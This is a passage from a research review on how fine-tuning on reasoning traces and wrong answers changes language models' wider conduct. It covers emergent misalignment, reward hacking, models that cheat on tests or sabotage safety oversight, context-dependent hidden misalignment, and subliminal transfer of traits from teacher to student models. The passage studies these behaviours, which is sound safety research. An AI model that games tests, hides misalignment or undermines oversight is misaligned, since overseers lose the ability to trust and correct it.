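| Qwen3-4B | +12.2 | +10.5 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +1.5 | −0.6 | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.6 | +2.5 | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | −4.7 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.4 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
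| Mixtral-8x7B | +4.0 | +4.8 | +14.2 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −2.4 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The average rises with the three ordinary sets were about 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0 points. Yan and colleagues write that harmful answers increased in most cases, but they increased in only 13 of 24 and decreased in ten. The two OLMo models and Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed or became slightly safer. Qwen3-4B got worse by 12 points after training on bare calculations, so written reasoning can't be the cause in that case.

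A control experiment does suggest that reasoning matters on average. When the researchers kept the mathematics problems but had the models only copy text from them, the share of harmful answers fell by 0.05 points, whereas it rose by 5.27 points after training with reasoning.

The rewritten traces are the more convincing evidence. Yan and colleagues had noticed three "effort-minimising" patterns that recurred in both mathematical and harmful responses: confirming a first idea without re-examining it, relying on familiar options instead of analysing the problem, and following only part of the instructions. Training on traces with these patterns raised the share of harmful answers by about 15 points on average. Training on traces without them raised it by about 2, but that average depends entirely on Mixtral, and five of the eight models became safer. The two sets of traces were similar in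 length, so length can't explain the difference.

According to Yan and colleagues, the patterns neither lead to wrong answers nor contain anything harmful. Filtering out wrong answers or dangerous content would therefore not remove these traces. But a model inserted the patterns on request, so they are probably much denser than in ordinary data, and we can infer little from the 15 points about how much harm a typical set of traces would do.

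Some of the large gap between the two studies may come from whether a model writes a trace at all. Without further training, Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 23.1% of requests with its thinking mode on and 7.6% with it off. Three other Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Yong and Bach compared models that answer more or less directly with models that reason first, so their figures combine the effect of training on traces with the effect of writing one before answering. They also used a lower threshold for harm and mostly tested models with much more reasoning training.

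### Right answers by guessing and checking

A model can also get right answers by confirming its first idea without re-examining it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for this in eleven models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the essential step with guessing, searching or recalling an answer and checking that it fitted. In one shortcut, the model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", and then tested a candidate.

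Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A developer who keeps only solutions with right answers needs to know how many of those contain shortcuts. On the two harder levels together, that share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model. For most of the stronger models, it was between 11% and 24%.

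These figures come from a panel of models that agreed with human experts on 75% of 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren, Zhai and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but the low ones may be overestimates. If those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of the solutions used one, because it would wrongly flag more solutions than it missed.

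A shortcut can also be logically valid. In the main example from Ren, Zhai and colleagues, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but a match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation. A student would learn something useful from this method. Guessing a formula in physics and checking that it fits one observation is much worse, since other formulas might fit too.

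To find out how much the models depended on shortcuts, the researchers told three of the stronger ones to avoid them and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of this instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a proper derivation.

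Training data could easily contain many such traces. Developers want hard problems, where shortcuts are most common, and they favour short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Ren, Zhai and colleagues tentatively suggest that whole numbers and names may be easier to guess and check than formulas. Grading each step instead of the answer might not help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy step-by-step graders with convincing steps unrelated to how they reached the answer.

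Ren, Zhai and colleagues didn't train any student models, so we can only infer that a student would learn to guess and check from these traces. It probably would, because students pick up other habits that recur in a teacher's work. It is much less certain whether this habit would affect their conduct. The guessed answers resemble the confirming pattern in Yan and colleagues' rewritten traces, but those traces also contained two other patterns, and the experiment didn't train on each one separately.

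## Does training on wrong answers change a model's wider conduct?

Mathematics traces can weaken a model's refusals even when their answers are right. Training on wrong answers might also cause emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

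*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that appears outside the training subject and isn't just a loss of ability. An emergently misaligned model may suggest harm in reply to an innocent question. This differs from a loss of safeguards, where the model helps a user who asks for something harmful.

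### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One was trained to answer the same requests with secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned.

The second control is the most important for wrong-answer traces. Its training text contained the same faults, so the faults alone can't have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the bad code without assuming bad intentions. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake or sabotage.

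Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they phrased the questions like the training requests, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same phrasing, and GPT-4o barely showed the effect. Including a good reason for the fault in training seems to remove most of the misalignment, but some can remain when prompts resemble the training requests.

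Insecure code also affects fewer models than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. They also note that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

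Most of the models trained in the wrong-answer studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so training them on insecure code would probably change their wider conduct little. Training on wrong advice can affect much smaller models than insecure code does.

### Wrong advice and wrong mathematics

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each type of answer in each subject, so the copies trained on wrong answers saw no correct ones. They then asked each copy 44 questions unrelated to its training and counted the answers that showed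 malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Misalignment rates were similar across the eight subjects, including mathematics and science, and higher than after training on insecure code.

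Misalignment also occurred without any examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law or cars. The model became misaligned in many of these runs, though less so than a version without safety training.

Chua and colleagues (2025) studied other reasoning models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in this study, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after training on medical data, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B.

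Training a model to cheat on harmless tasks can also affect its wider conduct, as Taylor and colleagues found in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), though Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect in the two Qwen3 models as weak or absent. Whether a model counts as misaligned can depend on the test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions that cheated on their tests. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it became more likely to sabotage safety oversight and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to know the answer.

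Chen and colleagues (2025) first drew attention to the effects of training on mistaken mathematics in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits they studied as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They found that training a model on invalid solutions to mathematics problems pushed it towards the "evil" trait. A later experiment varied how wrong the solutions were.

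### From a small slip to nonsense

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, built their training sets in three steps:

1. A model wrote a wrong solution to each school word problem. Its instructions told it to let one step go wrong in a natural way, carry the false value forward and state the result with confidence.
2. The model rewrote each solution three times, making it more wrong each time.
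3. Another model rated every version for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels with 1,672 questions each.

The correct answer to one problem, 90% of half of 240, is 108. A solution from the mildest level correctly sets up 120 × 0.90 but gives 110. A solution from the worst level changes 90% to 10%, doubles 240 instead of halving it, and multiplies the resulting 480 by 0.5 to get 240.

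A separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B was trained on each level of error severity. After training on the mildest errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, over 60% were, with little loss of general ability. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports produced the same pattern, although they contained nothing harmful.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the effect on a model's wider conduct depends on whether the model believes the answers it learns to give. Before training, they measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to the wrong one. The stronger this preference, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject. After training, it wrote wrong answers to new questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

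That experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity, because the least believable answers were also the strangest. A second experiment, which used 12 recent news events with their outcomes reversed, comes closer. The model generated one set of answers under instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. It generated the other under instructions that described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The instructions were deleted before training. For 11 of the 12 events, the coherent version caused less misalignment, and models trained on it came to believe the false outcome more deeply.

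The two versions also differ in wording, so belief is not the only thing that changed. Among models that kept the same degree of belief in the true outcome, those trained on the coherent version were less misaligned, so something besides belief must contribute.

OpenAI's results fit the disbelief explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because copies trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. GPT-4o had also written both kinds of error on request, so it may have known that even the subtle ones were false.

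### Why a narrow fault might spread

Wang and colleagues explain the spread through personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Some of these characters are malicious or sarcastic. Training can easily make bad advice more probable by strengthening one of them, but this also makes the character's other habits more probable.

A simple mixture captures the idea, though Wang and colleagues don't use this formula:

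p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, pₖ is the probability that character k would give that answer, and wₖ is the weight the model puts on character k. Training on y favours the characters most likely to have written it.

Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of 1% and a helpful one with 99%. The malicious character would slip insecure code into an ordinary program half the time, and the helpful one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single example of such code would raise the malicious character's weight to about 34%. If the user asks for insecure code to show a class, both characters might write it half the time, so the weight would stay at 1%. These numbers are invented, and real training moves in much smaller steps, but the example shows why the legitimate request could make such a difference.

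The best evidence for personas comes from changing a model's internal activity directly. Wang and colleagues found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents that best matched those features included recurring stories about villains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, so it is less likely to be a by-product of that training.

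Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misaligned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern, which suggests that misaligned models aren't simply playing one. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

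Dubiński and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. A model may learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The trained model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

### How wrong-answer traces differ

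The wrong answers in these experiments have little in common with the failed attempts that students learn from in the capability studies.

| | Wrong answers in the conduct experiments | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Usually a request for a wrong answer | The teacher tried and failed |
| Form | Usually short and confident | Often long, with checks and changes of approach |
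| Subject | Advice, code, trivia, mathematics | Mostly mathematics, code and science |
| Share of the training set | Usually all of it | All of it in experiments, part of it in released datasets |

**Honest and deliberate errors.** No experiment in this literature has compared honest errors with deliberate ones while holding the problem, the writer and the final answer fixed. The code control comes closest in one respect, because it changed the apparent purpose of a fault without changing the fault.

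Wang and colleagues trained models on 5,039 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions, and on 3,516 good ones for comparison. They also used human-written code with real security holes. As long as the trained models remained coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned, whichever set they had trained on. Some misaligned answers appeared once the models became incoherent, but training on good human answers could also cause this. The feature linked to malicious characters stayed mostly inactive.

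That is encouraging, but it's a weak test of honest error. The models started to become incoherent after five to ten training steps, so the coherent ones may have trained too briefly to show misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appears late, after the model has nearly mastered the task. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data. Students in the capability studies often train for much longer than these models did.

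A student model may be able to recognize an error that its teacher made unintentionally. In the invented Countdown trace, for example, the student assigns a high probability to the correct difference but is trained on the wrong one. If training on answers a model can recognize as false causes misalignment, a strong student trained on a weak teacher's failures would be at more risk than a weak student that can't detect the errors.

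The students in the two studies learned very different things, though. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models learned to answer new questions wrongly, while Yu and colleagues' student got better at solving even the problems whose failed attempts it was trained on. It evidently didn't learn a general habit of giving wrong answers, so there is less reason to expect the broader habits that might come with that. This is an inference from the student's accuracy, since Yu and colleagues didn't test its conduct.

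**Short answers and long attempts.** One wrong training answer in *Knowingly Wrong* places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. If the student gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.001, that word adds 6.9 to the loss. If the answer's eleven other tokens add 0.3 each, "Madrid" accounts for about two thirds of the total. In the 40-step trace described earlier, the false product accounts for about 1% of the loss. The short answer therefore mostly teaches the student to say something false, while the long trace mostly teaches it how to work on a problem. This difference may protect a student trained on long wrong traces from wider changes in conduct, but that is conjecture, and both sets of numbers are invented.

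Dubiński and colleagues isolated the effect of adding a reasoning trace, but the wrong answers in their study were deliberate lies. They had Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, as a game described in its instructions. They then trained one set of DeepSeek-V3.1 models on its reasoning traces and answers, and another on the answers alone. When the test repeated the instructions from training, the models trained with traces gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for those trained without them.

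They think that the traces help by giving an innocent reason for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. A sincere failed attempt might also give an innocent reason for its error, because it shows the writer trying to solve the problem. But it doesn't include a statement that the answer is wrong, and nobody has tested whether the visible effort has the same effect. Reasoning alone also doesn't guarantee good conduct. After training that rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, its traces sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

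**Harmful and harmless subjects.** Experiments have tested fairly well whether wrong answers must be about a harmful subject to misalign a model. Training on wrong mathematics and science answers misaligned GPT-4o about as much as training on wrong health advice, and training on wrong trivia, cooking and sports answers misaligned Qwen. So a developer can't assume that wrong-answer traces are safe just because they are about mathematics.

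Li and colleagues' distance result suggests that training on long mathematical traces should affect a model's everyday conversation less than training on short pieces of advice. But the incorrectly solved word problems that raised misalignment above 60% were also mathematics, with only a few lines of working and a plain answer. An experiment that changes only the length of the working could show how much length matters.

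**The share of wrong examples.** With the total held at 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only at 75%. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share and reported noticeable effects on conduct only when more than 75% of the advice was wrong, but their paper is inconsistent about what share is dangerous.

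Real trace datasets can easily exceed the lower of these thresholds. Almost half the answers in the s1 dataset are wrong, and about two thirds of the programs in OpenCodeReasoning failed at least one test. If honest errors had the same effect as deliberate ones, the share of errors in these datasets would not be low enough to make them safe.

Training on good examples can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to bring a model trained on insecure code almost back to normal. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 ordinary conversations had a similar effect on standard tests, but a small amount of misalignment remained when the prompt resembled the code data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports another apparently rapid recovery that was largely due to the length of the training responses.

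### The missing experiment

Searches of the literature found no study that measured emergent misalignment in student models trained on sincere reasoning traces that reach wrong answers. The searches weren't exhaustive, so one may exist.

A few experiments come close to testing this. Kabra and colleagues tested one kind of conduct, reliance on stereotypes, in models trained on wrong-answer reading traces, but the models' very low scores don't necessarily reflect prejudice. In Yong and Bach's work, s1.1 refused far fewer requests after training on a mixture of right-answer and wrong-answer traces, so the effect of the wrong ones is unknown. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment, training on the mildest errors, which resemble near misses, caused 4% misalignment. However, a model made those errors on purpose, and the experiment didn't include reasoning models.

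Sincere traces could also affect conduct without any malicious persona. In these traces, the teacher often confirms a first idea without really checking it, as happened with the graph of Sam's journey. Yan and colleagues found that, even without training, starting a model's reasoning with a sentence that committed it to this pattern or one of two similar ones raised the share of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points on average. If these patterns are more common in wrong-answer traces than in right-answer traces, students could become less safe by learning to reason carelessly, but nobody seems to have counted how often the patterns occur in each.

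A direct test would start with problems that a teacher model solves only some of the time. For each problem, researchers would keep one trace that reaches the right answer and one that reaches a wrong answer through an honest mistake. They would then ask the same teacher to write a deliberately wrong trace of similar length that ends in the same wrong answer and doesn't mention the request. They would train three copies of one student model, each on a different set of traces. Comparing the students trained on the two wrong sets would isolate the effect of intent, and comparing the student trained on honest mistakes with the one trained on right answers would show whether honest mistakes affect wider conduct.

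A small student model might resist any kind of emergent misalignment, so a null result would mean little unless training on bad medical advice could misalign the same model. Some test questions should look like mathematics problems, since a context-dependent persona might appear only there. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so the researchers should measure deception, dangerous advice and refusals separately, and check that the student hasn't just become less capable.

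Suitable data already exist. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) fine-tunes models on 10,000 traces distilled from DeepSeek, with no harmful content, to study how such training weakens safeguards. Splitting a set like this by whether the final answer is correct would be an easy first step. Chandra and colleagues' student models could also be used, because some trained on ordinary failures and others on solutions that a model had deliberately made nonsensical. These students have already been tested extensively on mathematics, and researchers could now ask them open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly.

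## Can a trait pass through traces that show no sign of it?

In most experiments so far, the training text contained some hint of what the student would learn, such as a remark about passing the tests or a plainly false answer. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

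### Owls in number sequences

The best-known experiment works like this:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

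In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the students named the owl 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strict format check removed between 23% and 38% of the lists.

Numbers can carry such a preference because a model's tokens aren't independent. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and how putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls. Such pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persists when students train only on other tokens. It depends mostly on a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss removed most of the effect.

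Cloud and colleagues repeated the number experiment with a misaligned teacher, and its students gave more unethical and dangerous answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't identify the ones associated with a trait better than chance. This makes an obvious code unlikely but doesn't rule out every association.

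### Reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher

In the most important experiment for developers who train on reasoning traces, Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher solve math problems step by step instead of generating number lists. Their filter was considerably stricter than ordinary answer filtering. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Subliminal Learning*, they kept a trace only if its answer was right, its format was clean, and another model judged its reasoning free of misalignment.

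They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining traces and asked it open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics. Some of its answers recommended violence or crime. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that students trained on similar traces from aligned teachers did not behave this way. Yong and Bach's models became less safe after training on ordinary reasoning traces, so this control is essential. It rules out the subject matter and the fine-tuning itself as explanations for the misalignment. The judge could still have missed something that a careful human reader would have noticed.

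Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared how strongly misalignment passes from teacher to student through mathematics and through general requests. They made four misaligned teachers by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport. Each student started from the original Llama model and trained on a teacher's responses to either 1,200 general requests or 7,500 competition problems per pass. For the general requests, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove misaligned or incoherent teacher responses.

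The students learned in one of three ways. Some imitated the teacher's text, as in supervised fine-tuning. Others matched the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The rest wrote their own text and had the teacher score each token, which is the on-policy distillation described earlier. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four teachers. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' was 83.3%.

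| How the student learned | General requests | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Writing its own text, with the teacher scoring it | 67.2 | 24.5 |

Students trained on mathematics picked up much less misalignment than students trained on general requests, even with six times as many examples. Their misalignment rate still rose from the original model's 6.7% to 25.6%. The table compares students with the original model, not with students of an aligned teacher, so mathematics training alone might account for part of the rise. It seems unlikely to account for all of it, because Askin and colleagues also found that an aligned teacher restored alignment in misaligned students with every kind of data they tried.

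In another comparison, students matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to the same problems, which the teacher hadn't written. The students' answers were misaligned 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. About 70% of the increase occurred without any text from the misaligned teacher. A developer who trains on a teacher's probabilities can't remove the trait by checking the text, because much of the trait doesn't come from the text.

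Filtering also did not reduce misalignment when the student was trained on its own responses. With another model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed the student's misaligned responses before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of them. After three passes, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

Reasoning traces can pass on harmless preferences too. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it write traces for GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions. They removed references to the animal and trained students on the rest. The students rarely named the animal when asked for their favourite in the usual way, but did so more often when the question also asked for step-by-step reasoning. This effect was stronger on average in students trained on the commonsense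 traces than in those trained on the mathematics traces. A developer who tested these students only with short, direct questions would have missed much of what they had learned.

### Why almost any text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher acquires a trait through one small training step. If the student then takes a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, it can't move away from the teacher on that trait.

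A simplified version of the argument, close to the single-step case in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), needs only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and L a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. The teacher's step is

θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ, with Δ = −∇L(θ₀)

where ε is a small number. For an input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

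δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

The effect on the trait loss is approximately ∇L · δ, which equals −Δ · δ. So

change in L ≈ −ηε ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the trait loss either falls or stays the same, whether the input x is a number list, a mathematics problem or anything else. The loss stays the same only if JΔ is zero, which means the teacher's new trait has no effect on its outputs for that input.

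A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its score for writing a certain number is a + 0.5b, and its preference for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 0.1, which raises the number's score by 0.05. The student trains only on that score. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its influence on the score, so matching the teacher raises the student's a by 0.04 and its b by 0.02. The student now gives the number the same score as the teacher and has gained a fifth of the teacher's added preference for owls.

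In a different model, the number's score might be a − 0.5b. A student that started from this model would match the same rise of 0.05 by raising a by 0.04 and lowering b by 0.02, which would weaken its preference for owls. This is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Without one, matching a change that accompanied the trait in the teacher may leave the trait unchanged in the student or weaken it.

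### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem covers only a small first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee later steps will keep moving the student towards the teacher. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) extends the analysis to a whole training run by adding up the steps. If S is the total push towards the trait and N is the combined effect of everything else, the trait ends up stronger whenever S > |N|. This is true by arithmetic, so it doesn't help a developer predict whether a particular run will meet the condition. If the student's base model is different from the teacher's, the paper adds the condition that the student must respond to the features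 that mark the teacher's text.

The experiments also fall outside the theorem because they filter the traces, so the student trains on only a selected part of the teacher's outputs. This selection could weaken or strengthen the push towards the trait, and the proof doesn't determine which.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl teachers, which had only a system prompt and whose parameters never changed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They found that such a prompt works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that a student trained on the resulting number lists learned a similar vector. When they cancelled the change along that direction in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. When they removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote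 any numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the original model didn't make it prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference from the numbers either.

One of their results shows that we can conclude little about complete training runs from the theorem. The proof concerns plain gradient descent, but in their experiments plain gradient descent failed to give the student the teacher's vector. The student did acquire it with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. Without this rescaling, a few very large gradients outweighed the small but consistent push towards the trait.

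### Paraphrases, generations and related traits

A teacher model can pass a trait to students even when it only paraphrases sentences and must preserve their meaning. Gisler and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software, told it to love a particular animal, and asked for faithful paraphrases. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The table shows how many percentage points more often students of this teacher named the animal than students of a neutral teacher did.

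| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

The more surprising result is in the last column, where a student's preference for dolphins increased after training on thousands of statements such as the claim that dolphins are bullies. Paraphrases of the same statements by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the increase. The researchers tried this only with the two animals that had already shown the largest effects, and no person checked the whole set for small changes in meaning.

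A trait can also survive several rounds of training. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists that this teacher generated, then used the student as the next teacher. They ran three separate chains of ten generations each. The first teachers mentioned owls in every response to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students, then by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 responses.

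The researchers chose two of the three teachers because they produced many usable lists, so these chains aren't typical. In a separate chain, the teacher mostly answered with words, so few of its lists passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But on every test question, their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A student can therefore carry a trait that a particular test doesn't reveal.

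The student may also acquire a slightly different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with different favourite colours, cities or animals. A teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first in the other 24.7%, still well above the roughly 3% expected by chance with 30 traits in each comparison. The gains were concentrated among related traits, including when the data consisted of GSM8K solutions.

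These are gains in probability, and a large gain can still leave an answer rare. But the result suggests developers shouldn't test only for the exact trait they suspect. Zhao and Zhong didn't test whether misaligned conduct behaves as colours do. If it does, a teacher that flatters users could produce a student with some related fault.

### A judge's scores

In many reinforcement learning systems, the model being trained, or student, learns from scores given by another model, called a judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's preference could pass to a student through those scores. Two small student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge, usually a copy of the student's base model with a preference for some animal, gave each list a single score.

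Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text and pair of animals, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals by about 7%, and in many cases the students' actual answers hardly changed. When the judge came from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

They also found what the scores depended on. Judges favoured syllable strings that shared letters with the animal's name, and whether they preferred larger or smaller numbers varied with the animal. Traces with no visible sign of a trait can therefore contain a sign that nobody would think to look for.

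Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that some of these traits appeared in the students' answers. These judges are closer to a real safety problem than judges that love animals, but the students were very small models writing meaningless lists.

### How fragile the effect is

The most sceptical study is *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026). LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

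W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r sets how many columns B has, and α scales the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts about 65,500.

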